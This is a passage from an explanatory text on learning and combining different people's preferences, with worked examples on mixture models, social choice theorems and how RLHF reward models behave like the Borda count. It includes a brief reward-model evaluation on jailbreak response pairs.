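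In a simulated taxi game, Xu and Rivera took trained policies and changed 70 to 80 of their actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The classifiers should have rated these policies as less goal-directed, but gave them about the same score as the originals. When the researchers instead changed policies so that the taxi stood still less often, the scores went up. They concluded that the scores probably reflected how often the taxi stood still.

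## Estimating how values differ between people

Nearly all the choices so far have come from one person, or from several people who the observer assumed shared the same values. Real records often combine choices from people who want different things, as the flatmates' cake record did. The observer then needs a model of how values vary across the population as well as a choice model, and has to decide how much one person's choices count as evidence about another's values.

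### Four models of a population

The simplest model gives everybody one shared utility function and treats all disagreement as noise. Ziebart and colleagues fitted such a model to data from 25 taxi drivers. Sharing one utility function makes sense when people have the same goal and differ only in skill, as Kim and colleagues assume, or when there is too little data to fit a richer model.

At the other extreme, the observer fits a separate utility function to each person. This suits long individual records, such as a year of someone's dinners, but gives absurd results with short ones. If a record covers only two dinners and the person ordered salad at both, the best fit under the logit model is an infinitely strong preference for salad. The problem is milder if people judge items by the same few features, even if they judge those features differently. *Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking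 with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) describes each item by a small number of shared features and lets each person's score be any function of them.

A finite mixture assumes that there are K types of person. Type k has a utility function u_k and makes up a share w_k of the population, so the probability of everything that person i chose is

P(choices of i) = Σ_k w_k Π_j P(c_ij | u_k)

where c_ij is the person's j-th choice. To fit the model, the observer guesses the types, calculates how likely each person is to belong to each of them, refits the types using those probabilities as weights, and repeats. Mixtures suit populations with distinct groups, such as vegetarians and everyone else. *MiCRo* (2025) fits one to people's choices between pairs of answers to the same prompt, with K set by hand.

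Many tastes vary by degree, though, and a hierarchical model allows for this. Each person has their own utility weights θ_i, drawn from a population distribution whose average and spread are given by φ. The observer infers both levels together:

P(φ, θ₁, …, θₙ | c) ∝ P(φ) × Π_i [ P(θ_i | φ) × Π_j P(c_ij | θ_i) ]

Inside the brackets, the first factor is how common person i's tastes are, and the second is how well those tastes explain what person i chose. Everyone's choices help estimate φ, which then acts as the prior for each person. Statisticians call this partial pooling, and it is most useful when many people have made a few choices each.

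Suppose diners order salad 60% of the time on average, and they vary enough that the population data should count as ten extra dinners for each person, six of them with salad. Someone who ordered salad at both of two dinners then gets an estimate of 8/12, or 67%, instead of 100%. Someone who ordered it at 36 of 40 gets 84% instead of 90%, because the estimate depends less on the population when the person's own record is longer.

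*Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) gives an extreme example. Suppose a great many coins are each flipped twice, and two heads, two tails, heads then tails, and tails then heads each come up a quarter of the time. If the coins had different biases, matching results would be more common than mixed ones, so nearly all the coins must be fair. A coin that landed heads twice is therefore probably fair too, although from its own two flips alone we would estimate that it always lands heads.

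### What pooled choices hide

Two invented populations choose between A and B. In population X, everyone picks A with probability 0.60. In population Y, 80% of people pick A with probability 0.75 and the other 20% pick it with probability 0.001. The logit model with β = 1 converts each probability p into a utility difference between A and B of ln(p/(1 − p)).

| Group | Share of its population | Probability of picking A | Utility of A minus utility of B |
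|---|---|---|---|
| X, everyone | 100% | 0.60 | +0.41 |
| Y, majority | 80% | 0.75 | +1.10 |
| Y, minority | 20% | 0.001 | −6.91 |

The pooled choices in X and Y match almost exactly, since Y's average is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.001 = 0.6002. But the average utility difference in Y is 0.8 × 1.10 − 0.2 × 6.91 = −0.50, so Y prefers B on average, while X prefers A. An observer who fits one shared utility function estimates a difference of +0.41 in both cases, however many people they ask.

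The minority's strong feelings barely show in the pooled record because probabilities can't go below zero. Someone who dislikes A by 4.6 picks it once in a hundred times, and someone who dislikes it by 6.9 picks it once in a thousand. That 2.3 difference in dislike is more than twice the majority's preference for A, but it changes A's pooled share by less than a fifth of a percentage point.

Asking each person twice distinguishes the two populations, because both answers are A in 36% of cases in X and 45% in Y. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) turns this into a general measure by comparing how often two different people disagree with how often one person asked twice gives different answers. In Y, these rates are 48% and 30%, and the gap of 18 percentage points comes entirely from lasting differences between people. In X, the two rates are equal, so there is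 no gap.

Saravanan and colleagues also consider people who would rather not choose. Choices split evenly between two options could come from a population where everyone wavers, one where half the people always want one option and half always want the other, or one where nobody has a preference and everyone flips a coin because they have to answer. Asking each person repeatedly distinguishes the second population from the other two, but the observer has to let people say they have no preference to identify the third.

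The calculation assumes that a person's two answers are independent once their values are fixed. Someone who remembers the first answer and repeats it to seem consistent will appear to have a firm preference, so the observer might do better to wait a week before asking again.

### How many types to assume

A simplicity prior can help an observer decide how many types of people there are. The observer adds the bits needed to describe a model to the bits needed to record the choices using that model, where a choice with probability P takes −log₂ P bits. The best model is the one with the smallest total.

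Suppose 100 people from Y make one choice each. Both the one-type and the two-type model predict A 60% of the time, so encoding the choices takes 97 bits under either. The two-type model also needs two more numbers, the second group's size and its probability of picking A. Inference with a simplicity prior therefore selects one shared utility function and misses the minority. Observing one choice each from a million more people would not change this.

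With ten choices from each of the 100 people, the typical costs are very different:

| Bits needed | One type | Two types |
|---|---|---|
| To record the choices, given each person's type | 970.9 | 651.3 |
| To record who belongs to which type | 0 | 72.2 |
| Total | about 971 | about 724 |

A number estimated from 1,000 choices takes about 5 bits to write down to the precision the data support. The two extra numbers therefore add about 10 bits but save 247, so the same simplicity prior that previously favored leaving out the minority now strongly favors including it. With only two choices each, 100 people would save about 10 bits, which makes the case borderline. But adding people does help once each person makes two choices, and 1,000 people would save about 100 bits.

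Estimates can still miss very small groups. If only one of the 100 people had the minority's tastes and each person made ten choices, recognising a second type would save about 12 bits, barely more than the number needed to add that type.

Finding the minority also doesn't tell the observer how much its members dislike A, so the number of types becomes clear long before the population's average utility difference does. The 20 members make 200 choices in total and will most likely never pick A. If their true probability of picking A were 0.01, there would still be a 13% chance that they never picked it, and the population average would be −0.04. If the probability were 0.0001, that chance would be 98%, and the average would be −0.96.

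A hierarchical model that assumes the wrong shape for the distribution of values can mispredict individuals even when its average and spread are right. Suppose someone from Y picks B twice. The two-type model gives an 80% probability that they belong to the minority and a 15% probability that they will pick A next. A smooth beta distribution with the same average and spread puts the probability of A at 27%, because it has no separate group of people who almost never pick A.

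### How many answers from each person

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that if people belong to two or more types, and choice probabilities vary continuously with utility, no method can learn from anonymous choices which options have the higher average utility. They also show that no estimator in a very broad class, which includes maximum likelihood, can recover even how much utilities vary.

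Their remedy is to record which pairs of choices came from the same person, without recording who that person was. Let J₁ be the probability that someone picks A both times and J₂ the probability that they pick A and then B. The variance of people's utility differences is then roughly

V = (J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)²) / σ′(m)²

where m is the average utility difference and σ′(m) is the slope of the logit curve at m. For Y the numerator is 0.45 − 0.36 = 0.09. The observer then looks for the m that satisfies

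share who pick A ≈ σ(m) + ½ σ″(m) V

The last term corrects for the curve's bend, which an ordinary pooled estimate ignores.

This is only an approximation, and it fails for Y. In a third population, Z, half the people pick A with probability 0.90 and the other half with probability 0.30. The pooled share choosing A is 0.60 and both answers are A in 45% of cases, as in Y, so an observer who sees only pairs of answers can't distinguish the two populations. The average utility difference in Z is +0.67. For both populations, the solution nearest the uncorrected estimate is about +0.70, which is very close to the truth for Z but further from the truth for Y than the uncorrected estimate of +0.41.

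A third answer would distinguish Y from Z, since all three answers are A in 34% of cases in Y and 38% in Z. But other populations would still match Y on three answers. Tian and colleagues explain that t answers per person reveal only the averages of p, p², and so on up to pᵗ. With enough people, the error in the estimated distribution of p falls in proportion to 1/t, and no method can make it fall faster.

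The average utility difference is an average of ln(p/(1 − p)), and the averages of finitely many powers of p don't determine it. Aiyer and Shao (2026) therefore ask, in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, how many answers are enough to rank the options correctly. If utilities lie between 0 and 1 and everyone has the same known β, the number grows only with log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest gap between two options' average utilities.

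The obvious method needs far more, on the order of 1/Δ². It estimates each person's utility difference, keeps the estimate within the allowed range, and averages. Someone at the top of the range can get an estimate that is too low but never one that is too high, so the average is biased. One of Aiyer and Shao's better methods replaces ln(W/(d − W)), for someone who picks A in W of d answers, with

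H_W − H_(d−W), where H_k = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k

Seven As in ten answers then count as 0.76 instead of 0.85, and ten in ten count as 2.93 instead of infinity. The bias shrinks exponentially as d grows, at a rate that depends on how extreme people's preferences are. The minority in Y has such extreme preferences that this method would need nearly fifty answers from each person before its average became negative.

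Few datasets come close to that. Aiyer and Shao cite a January 2024 dataset from Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of AI models, with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. However, not everyone has to answer many times, because another of their methods draws the number of repeats at random for each person, so that most people answer once or twice and a few answer often. In one set of simulations, the average never exceeded 2.24.

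An observer who already knows the types can avoid repeated questions altogether. Shirali and colleagues suggest asking one person of each type and keeping only the unanimous answers. If we treat Y as five equal types, four of which happen to agree, the odds that a unanimous group chose A are

(0.75/0.25)⁴ × (0.001/0.999) ≈ 0.081

The logarithm is −2.51, and a fifth of that is −0.50, the correct average. But such a group is unanimous only about 0.4% of the time. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any method that learns the best policy for the average directly from such data must discard every disagreement. They suggest estimating each type's rewards separately where possible, then averaging them.

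### Response times

A single answer can reveal more if the observer also records how long it took. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology. In this model, a person gathers noisy impressions of two options, A and B, and the running total drifts towards the better one at a speed v equal to the utility difference. They choose when the total reaches a boundary, +b for A or −b for B, so strong preferences produce quick answers. The probability of choosing A is 1/(1 + exp(−2bv)), which is the logit formula again.

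If b = 1, the average answer takes 0.99 units of time in X, whichever option people pick. In Y, the majority takes 0.91 on average and the minority 0.29. About half the people who pick B in Y belong to the minority, so answers of B take 0.60 on average, while answers of A take 0.91. The share of answers for A is 60% in both populations, but the quick answers of B in Y show that some people feel strongly.

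Echenique and colleagues derive a weight for each response time. When answers of A count as positive and answers of B as negative, the weighted average equals the population's average utility difference. They estimate b from the same response times, mainly the shortest ones. As the number of people grows, the estimate converges to the true average, even if each person answers only once and anonymously.

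The proof assumes that everyone follows the drift-diffusion model with the same boundary. Someone in a hurry has a low boundary and answers quickly, so the observer will mistake their haste for a strong preference. The observer also has to subtract the time spent reading the options from the response time, because reading time doesn't depend on preference.

The researchers tested the method on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one after a delay of up to a year. With 5,000 anonymous choices, the direction of the estimated average preference had a similarity of 0.998 to the target, where 1 is a perfect match. With choices alone, the similarity levelled off at about 0.994, so the method improved only slightly on an estimate that was already close to the target. The target was the average of logit estimates from each participant's own choices, so the test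 shows agreement with estimates from longer records but doesn't check whether those estimates match what people valued.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) adds absolute judgements, in which people report whether an option meets each of two fixed standards. Suppose 84% of diners call a dish acceptable, 16% call it excellent, and these standards correspond to utilities of 0 and 1. If the diners' utilities follow a bell curve, their mean and standard deviation must both be 0.5. However, a bell curve would describe Y poorly, and people may disagree about what counts as excellent.

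### Different values or different care

People can also differ in how carefully they answer. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) model someone who considers some questions properly and answers the others at random. The people in X might prefer A as much as the majority in Y does but consider only 40% of the questions properly. They would then choose A 60% of the time (0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.60), and their true utility difference would be 1.10 instead of 0.41.

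Both explanations predict that the person will choose A twice in 36% of cases, so repeating the question doesn't distinguish them. The observer needs questions on which the person has a very strong preference. On such questions, someone who is attentive 40% of the time will still pick their favourite option only 70% of the time. Liu and colleagues propose judging annotators by whether their own answers are consistent, because annotators may have good reasons to disagree with an expert. *Users as Annotators* (2025) estimates each user's attentiveness from their choices, but needs a prior over the whole population to choose between explanations that fit equally well.

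The noise constant β matters here, as it did for the salad dinners. If the minority in Y has a β of 6.9 instead of 1, they dislike A by only 1 unit, and the population's average changes from −0.50 to +0.68. Every average in this section assumes that β is the same for everybody, and neither repeated questions nor a better count of types can test that assumption.

### When there are more than two options

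Even when menus have more options, researchers still need to know which choices came from the same person. Suppose a canteen serves salad (a), burgers (b), cake (c) and fruit (d), and everyone always picks their favourite from whatever is available. In one population, half the people rank the dishes abcd from best to worst, and half rank them badc. In another, half rank them abdc and half bacd.

Two populations can make the same choices from every menu of salad, burgers, cake and fruit, yet differ in how their preferences are combined. In both populations, when salad and burgers are available, half the people choose each. If only one of them is available, everyone takes it, and if only cake and fruit are left, half choose each. But the people who prefer salad to burgers also prefer cake to fruit in the first population, and fruit to cake in the second. A canteen that wants to sell set lunches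 needs to know which population it serves, but it can't learn this from anonymous choices, however many it collects.

Peter Fishburn published the classic example of this kind in 1998, according to *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026). Choices do uniquely reveal the distribution of preferences if the options are lotteries and everyone maximises expected utility. *Random Utility and Limited Consideration* (2018) mentions another sufficient restriction, called single crossing, which means that the possible rankings can be ordered so that each pair of options swaps places at most once from the first ranking to the last.

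However, the restriction has to be right. The canteen's records imply the first population if the observer allows only abcd, abdc and badc, in that order, but the second if the observer allows only abdc, abcd and bacd. It is safer to observe the same people choosing from several menus, which *Random Non-Expected Utility* (2020) recommends for identifying preferences. In the canteen, it is enough to ask each person to choose between salad and a burger, and then between cake and fruit.

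## Combining the values of different people

Even after learning all that each person's choices can show about their values, a helper that acts for several people at once still needs an aggregation rule, which turns their preferences into one ranking or utility function. One such rule is to add up everyone's utilities, but the sum only makes sense if a unit of one person's utility means the same as a unit of another's.

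Ann and Ben are going on holiday together and can only go to one place. Here are their utilities (invented, like the other small examples below):

| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Ski at a good resort (X) | 1 | 0.1 |
| Ski at a slightly worse resort (W) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Go to the beach (Y) | 0 | 1 |
| Stay at home (Z) | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying all of Ann's utilities by ten changes none of her choices, even between gambles. But it raises the total for the good resort from 1.1 to 10.1, while the total for the beach stays at 1. Choices determine each person's utility function only up to this kind of rescaling, so a helper can't learn from them how much Ann should count relative to Ben.

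### What Harsanyi and Arrow proved

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding utilities in 1955. He assumed that each person's preferences between gambles follow expected utility theory, that the group's preferences do so too, and that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever everyone in it is. He proved that the group's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the individual ones, apart from an added constant:

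U = w₁ × u(Ann) + w₂ × u(Ben)

The assumptions of Harsanyi's theorem don't determine the weights, so they don't determine whether the good resort beats the beach in the holiday example. It does if w₁ is more than 0.9 times w₂.

People have also questioned Harsanyi's assumptions. If Ann and Ben want a single concert ticket equally and have equal weights, a weighted sum gives the same score to handing Ann the ticket and to tossing a coin for it, although the coin toss seems fairer. The economist Peter Diamond made this objection in 1967. Harsanyi also assumed that people agree on the probabilities. If Ann and Ben each believe they are the better chess player, they may both want to bet the holiday money on a game, but their agreement is a poor reason for a helper to recommend the bet.

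Kenneth Arrow had shown in 1951 how little a group can do with rankings alone. Suppose there are at least three options and people may rank them in any order. Arrow proved that no rule can always produce a consistent group ranking and also meet these conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two (independence).
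- There is no dictator, whose preferences the group always follows.

Arrow's theorem leaves open which requirement to give up. Voting on each pair by majority meets all three conditions, but the result may not be a ranking. If three people rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Most voting rules give up independence instead.

Harsanyi's weighted sum avoids Arrow's result because it uses the strength of each person's preferences and a fixed way to compare that strength between people. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that using the strength of preferences without comparing it between people isn't enough to avoid Arrow's result.

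### Putting Ann and Ben on one scale

One way to choose the weights is to give everyone the same range, so that each person's worst option counts as 0 and their best as 1. The table already does this, and the good resort wins with a total of 1.1, against 1.0 for the beach. The case for equal ranges resembles the case for one person, one vote, since nobody can move the total by more than one unit.

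But the range depends entirely on the two most extreme options. Suppose the travel agent also offers a cruise. Ann values it at −1 because cruises make her seasick, and Ben values it at 0. Ann's range is now twice as wide, so each of her units counts half as much. On the new scale, the beach gets 1.5 and the good resort still gets 1.1. Adding a cruise that neither of them wants has changed the choice from the good resort to the beach.

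Another way is to give everyone's utilities the same variance across the options. Ann sees two good options and two bad ones, while only one option stands out for Ben. This gives Ann more influence over the choice between a typical pair of options when both people's utilities have equal ranges, and equal variances correct for it. Ann's standard deviation is 0.476 and Ben's is 0.406. Dividing each person's utilities by their standard deviation gives the beach a total of 2.46 and the good resort 2.35, so Ann and Ben go to the beach.

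This result also depends on which options are listed. If the worse ski resort closes, Ann has only one good option left, her variance falls, and the good resort wins by 2.34 to 2.22. Both reversals violate Arrow's independence condition, as we would expect from Sen's result.

Analysts who set the noise constant β to 1 for everyone have chosen a scale for comparing people's utilities, perhaps without meaning to. If Ben chooses twice as consistently as Ann, his inferred utilities are twice as large as hers for the same strength of feeling, so his preferences get twice the weight when the utilities are added.

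None of these methods measures whether Ann would enjoy skiing more than Ben would enjoy the beach. Harsanyi thought people could judge this by imagining themselves in someone else's position with that person's tastes. People often make such judgements, for example when they give up a seat to someone who looks more tired. But in doing so they rely on faces, words and a shared biology, all of which are missing from a record of choices.

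### Rules that don't add

Maximin picks the option that is best for whoever does worst. On the scale in the table, it picks skiing, where Ben gets 0.1, over the beach, where Ann gets 0. If Ann and Ben can leave the decision to chance, maximin picks a 53% chance of the good resort and a 47% chance of the beach, which gives each of them an expected value of 0.53.

Maximin protects people whom a sum would sacrifice to a large majority, but it also lets a tiny gain for the worst-off person outweigh any gain for everybody else. It also needs more information than a sum does. If we add 1 to all of Ann's utilities, her choices and the winner of any sum stay the same. But Ben now never does better than Ann, so maximin picks the beach.

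Multiplying the utilities avoids the problem of scale, because doubling all of Ann's numbers doubles every product and leaves the winner unchanged. Economists call the product Nash welfare. Somebody still has to choose which outcome counts as zero. If it is staying at home for both of them, the largest product comes from a 56% chance of skiing and a 44% chance of the beach. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that the product also favours broad approval. If one option gives everybody 2, while another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1, the sums are equal but the first option has the larger product.

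Ann and Ben could also go on separate holidays and get 1 each. A language model can similarly adapt to each user. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that place users in a shared space with a few dimensions, so a handful of comparisons is enough to locate a new user. They also mention ways to serve several groups without identifying anybody, such as showing a range of answers or picking at random among several reward models. Their main worry about personalisation is that it could narrow what people read and confirm what they already think.

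A model can't serve each person separately when everybody has to live with the same result, such as a city's speed limit or the temperature of a shared office. Serving each user separately can also ignore people who aren't users. For example, a chatbot that served only its user would explain how to cut down a stop sign, even though this would endanger everyone who drives past.

### What pooled preference training does by default

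Developers of language models usually combine many people's preferences without explicitly choosing an aggregation rule. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the language model to produce responses with high rewards. The standard reward model fits the logit formula to everyone's comparisons at once, as if they all came from one person whose choices are noisy.

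Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that this amounts to a voting rule known as the Borda count, which scores an option by how often people prefer it to the other options. Their theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can give each response any score. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof, which goes roughly like this:

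1. Let p(a, c) be the share of people who choose a over c, and r the fitted rewards. At the best fit, nudging the reward of a up or down no longer improves the predictions. Setting that derivative to zero gives

   Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ p(a, c)

   where σ is the logit curve and both sums run over all the other options c. The model predicts as many wins for a as a really has.
2. The right-hand side is the Borda count of a, apart from a constant factor.
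3. Add ½ to both sides, as if a had also tied with itself. The left-hand side is then F(r(a)), where F(t) = Σ σ(t − r(c)) now runs over every option, so F is the same function whichever option we started from.
4. F always increases with t, so the option with the higher Borda count must have the higher reward.

According to Halpern and colleagues, Ernst Zermelo had the equation in step 1 in 1929, but he assumed that the comparisons followed the logit formula. The theorem here doesn't need that assumption, so it holds however much people disagree.

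The Borda count can differ from the average utility because it counts how many people prefer something and mostly ignores how strongly they prefer it. Suppose 80% of people prefer A to B by 0.1 units of utility, the other 20% prefer B to A by 1 unit, and everyone answers without error. A wins 80% of comparisons and gets the higher reward, but B's average utility is higher by 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.12.

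Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for poorer students. If the developer trains the chatbot on users' comparisons of responses, it mentions the grant less often. That saves most users a few seconds, but a few poorer students might miss their chance to go to college. Averaging utilities would avoid this, but it would give more power to anybody with extreme preferences, which could be dangerous.

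The Borda count also depends on which options people compare. Suppose 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A.

| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda count (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A wins when A and B are the only responses, but adding C makes B win, even though nobody's preference between A and B has changed. The fitted reward for B is then about 0.31 higher than for A, so the model predicts that 42% of people will choose A over B, but 60% do.

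We can see the Borda count as another way to put people on a common scale. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it replaces each person's utility for an option with a percentile, the share of the other options that this person likes less, and then averages the percentiles. For Ann and Ben, this favours the good ski resort. The Borda count agrees with the average utility in one important case, when people's disagreements look like random noise of the same kind for every option. The Pell Grant doesn't fit this case, because people disagree about it far more than about most other advice.

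The next stage of training can make a majority's advantage much larger. In theory, the trained model produces each response in proportion to

original probability × exp(k × r)

where k sets how hard the developer optimises. Suppose the original model gives two responses equally often and 60% of people prefer A. With k = 1, the trained model gives A 60% of the time, matching the population. With k = 10, it gives A 98% of the time.

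### Learning the disagreement as well

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that outputs a distribution of possible scores for each response instead of a single number. One version outputs a mean and a variance, and the other assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores. The more people disagree about a response, the more spread out its scores should be.

They tested this on a dataset in which some labels favoured the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The reward model's input didn't include which goal a label reflected. The goal could often be guessed from the original prompts, since most of the harmful requests came with harmlessness labels, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data for the opposite goal. They then took 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. In each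 pair, one response was safe and the other gave the harmful help.

| Reward model | Scores the harmful response higher | Identifies the more helpful response |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, using the mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, using the lowest 1% | 20.3% | 66.4% |
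| Ten scores, using the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten scores, using the lowest 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from judging each response by the bottom of its range, which required it to be acceptable under both goals. Learning a distribution did not help on its own. This method is close to maximin and has the same drawback. A response that a few people would hate scores badly, however much everyone else would like it.

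The distributions also showed that the data were mixed. In the mean-and-variance version, differences between responses accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when all the labels were about helpfulness, 77% when all were about harmlessness, and 53% when the two were combined. A developer could treat a low figure as a warning to look for disagreement. However, the spread partly reflects the assumed shape of the distribution, since anonymous single comparisons don't determine how much utilities vary. The disagreement here was also between two sets of instructions, which is probably easier to detect than the many ways people differ.

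A separate distribution for each response doesn't show who disagrees. If opinions are divided about both the starter and the main course, the canteen can't tell whether the same diners lose out twice. Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, keep this information by learning a collection of complete reward functions. They look for ones that are Pareto-optimal, meaning here that each gets some comparison right that all the others get wrong. They prove that, without noise, the best policy for each group of like-minded people meets this condition.

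To find such functions, they start with a random collection of candidates and put all the comparisons in a random order. They discard every candidate that gets the first comparison wrong, then any that get the next one wrong, and so on, skipping any comparison that would eliminate all those left. They add the survivors to the next collection and repeat the process with new random orders, so that different groups' comparisons come first each time. Then they change the survivors slightly and begin again.

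Two groups preferred different doors in a simulated two-door maze. The method found a good policy for each group without information about who belonged to which. A simpler method did so for only one group. On the jailbreaks, the first method scored the harmful response higher in 17.6% of cases when the researchers averaged its reward functions, and in 15.0% when they used the lowest tenth. The 17.6% is lower than the rate for either distributional method using its mean. With the cautious scores, the ten-score model did slightly better, at 13.4%, but that would be a difference of only three of the 187 pairs. The groups were artificial, as in the other experiments.

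### Copies, majorities and unanimity

Voting theorists, like Arrow, judge voting rules by whether they meet general conditions, and researchers have begun to test preference training in the same way. One condition is that adding near-copies of an option shouldn't change the result. This matters for language models because they can produce the same answer in many different wordings.

Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B and to C, and 75% prefer B to C. A then has a Borda count of 0.6 and B has 0.575, so A wins. If the data also contain a paraphrase of C, 75% of people prefer B to that too, so B's count rises to 0.63 and B wins. Halpern and colleagues report a remedy by Ariel Procaccia and colleagues, who give a response less weight when the data contain similar responses. C and its paraphrase then share the weight that C had alone, and A wins again. The developer still has to decide how to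 measure similarity, and two answers with nearly the same wording can give opposite advice.

How developers process the data can also change the voting rule. Some take a majority vote on each pair before training, to remove what they regard as noise. The reward model then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many others each beats by a majority. In the earlier table, A beats both B and C, so this step alone changes the winner from B to A.

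Unanimity seems like a minimum requirement for a rule: if everyone prefers one response to another, the rule should rank it higher. The Borda count satisfies unanimity, but real reward models can violate it because they score responses by shared features and can't set each score freely. For example, a reward model might only be able to add or subtract a fixed amount for each word, while everyone likes a 100-word answer best, a 110-word answer second, and a 10-word answer least. The best fit gives longer answers higher rewards, because this gets the two comparisons with the 10-word answer right. It therefore ranks the 110-word answer above the 100-word answer, even though everyone prefers the shorter one.

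A reward that changes by the same amount with each word cannot get all three comparisons right, so this example is extreme. Luise Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that such failures can happen for a broad class of training objectives when the reward is a weighted sum of features. Halpern and colleagues add that later work extended the result to richer models. These theorems don't show how common the failures are in practice.

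### How much average utility a rule can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how far these methods can fall short of the best average utility. They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations. A method with a distortion of 2 might achieve only half of the best achievable average. They assume that everyone has the same β and that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 on a common scale, so they don't address the problem of comparing Ann's utilities with Ben's.

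We can see where the loss comes from by adding numbers to the example of the small majority preference. Suppose 80% of people value A at 0.1 and B at 0, while the other 20% value B at 1 and A at 0. The averages are 0.08 for A and 0.2 for B, so choosing A gives a ratio of 2.5. When everyone answered without error, as in the earlier example, A won easily. If people are instead Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, A wins only 47% of comparisons, because the majority is nearly indifferent and often picks B by chance. Noise helps here because it reveals that the majority doesn't care much. With β = 10, A wins 58% of comparisons, and with β at about 5, A and B each win half.

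At that point, imagine a long list of options just like A, with one B among them. Every comparison is now an even split. If each person answers once and anonymously, no method can find B except by luck, so the ratio will be close to 2.5. Gölz and colleagues turn this into a general result, in which no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

for every population when there are many options.

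A rule called maximal lotteries achieves this. It chooses a mix of options that wins at least half the time against any other mix. If one option beats every other by a majority, the rule always chooses that option. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all by equal margins, it picks each a third of the time. The method is known as Nash learning from human feedback when it is applied to language models.

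The proof uses the fact that the logit curve lies between two straight lines over the relevant range. If x has an average utility of U(x) and y has U(y), x beats y with a probability of at most

½ + β × [¼ U(x) − ℓ U(y)], where ℓ = (σ(β) − ½) / β

Let x be the chosen mix and y the best one. Since x wins at least half the time, the bracket can't be negative, so U(y)/U(x) is at most 1/(4ℓ), which equals the formula above. The proof for the Borda count has to use such a bound twice, so the Borda count's guarantee is the square of this number.

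| β | Chance of choosing an option worth 1 over one worth 0 | Maximal lotteries: distortion | Borda count: distortion at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The Borda count may do better than the last column suggests. Gölz and colleagues prove only that its distortion is always worse than that of maximal lotteries when there are at least three options, and grows at least in proportion to β.

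RLHF can do far worse when the developer limits how far the trained model may move from the original one, as developers usually do. An example adapted from Gölz and colleagues involves a canteen with β = 5, where 97% of diners value curry at 1, salad at 0.2 and burgers at 0. The other 3% value burgers at 1 and everything else at 0. The canteen runs a survey in which almost every question compares some dish with curry. Burgers beat curry 3.6% of the time, because the 3% almost always choose them, while salad beats it only 3.2% of the time. A reward model fitted to the survey therefore ranks burgers above salad. This matters only when the canteen can't serve curry. If the cook can hardly ever get the spices, the canteen will serve burgers, worth 0.03 on average, instead of salad, worth 0.19.

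Nash learning compares only mixes that the canteen can serve. Salad beats burgers 71% of the time, so the canteen would serve salad. In general, the limit doesn't worsen the guarantee for Nash learning, while the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with β. The example depends on most comparisons involving a dish that the canteen rarely serves. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the compared responses come from the original model.

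Public rankings of language models face the same issue. Arena fits the logit formula to all its visitors' votes, so it also ranks by something like the Borda count. It shows new and highly ranked models more often, which changes which models each one is compared with. Gölz and colleagues warn that the top model could be much less useful to the average visitor than another ranked model. However, their bounds describe the worst case, and they did not measure the actual gap.

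### Reasons to answer dishonestly

So far, everyone has answered truthfully, if noisily. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people can benefit from misreporting their preferences under the Borda count. In the earlier table, 60% of people wanted A and got B. If they all claim to prefer C to B, B wins only 40% of its comparisons with C, its Borda count falls from 70% to 40%, and A wins with 60%. A would still win if only slightly more than a third of them did this.

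One person's answers hardly matter in a large dataset, so an organised group is the greater risk. Someone who knows that a helper is learning from their behaviour could also mislead it without answering any questions. Ben might turn down a ski trip that he would have quite enjoyed, so that the helper books the beach next time.

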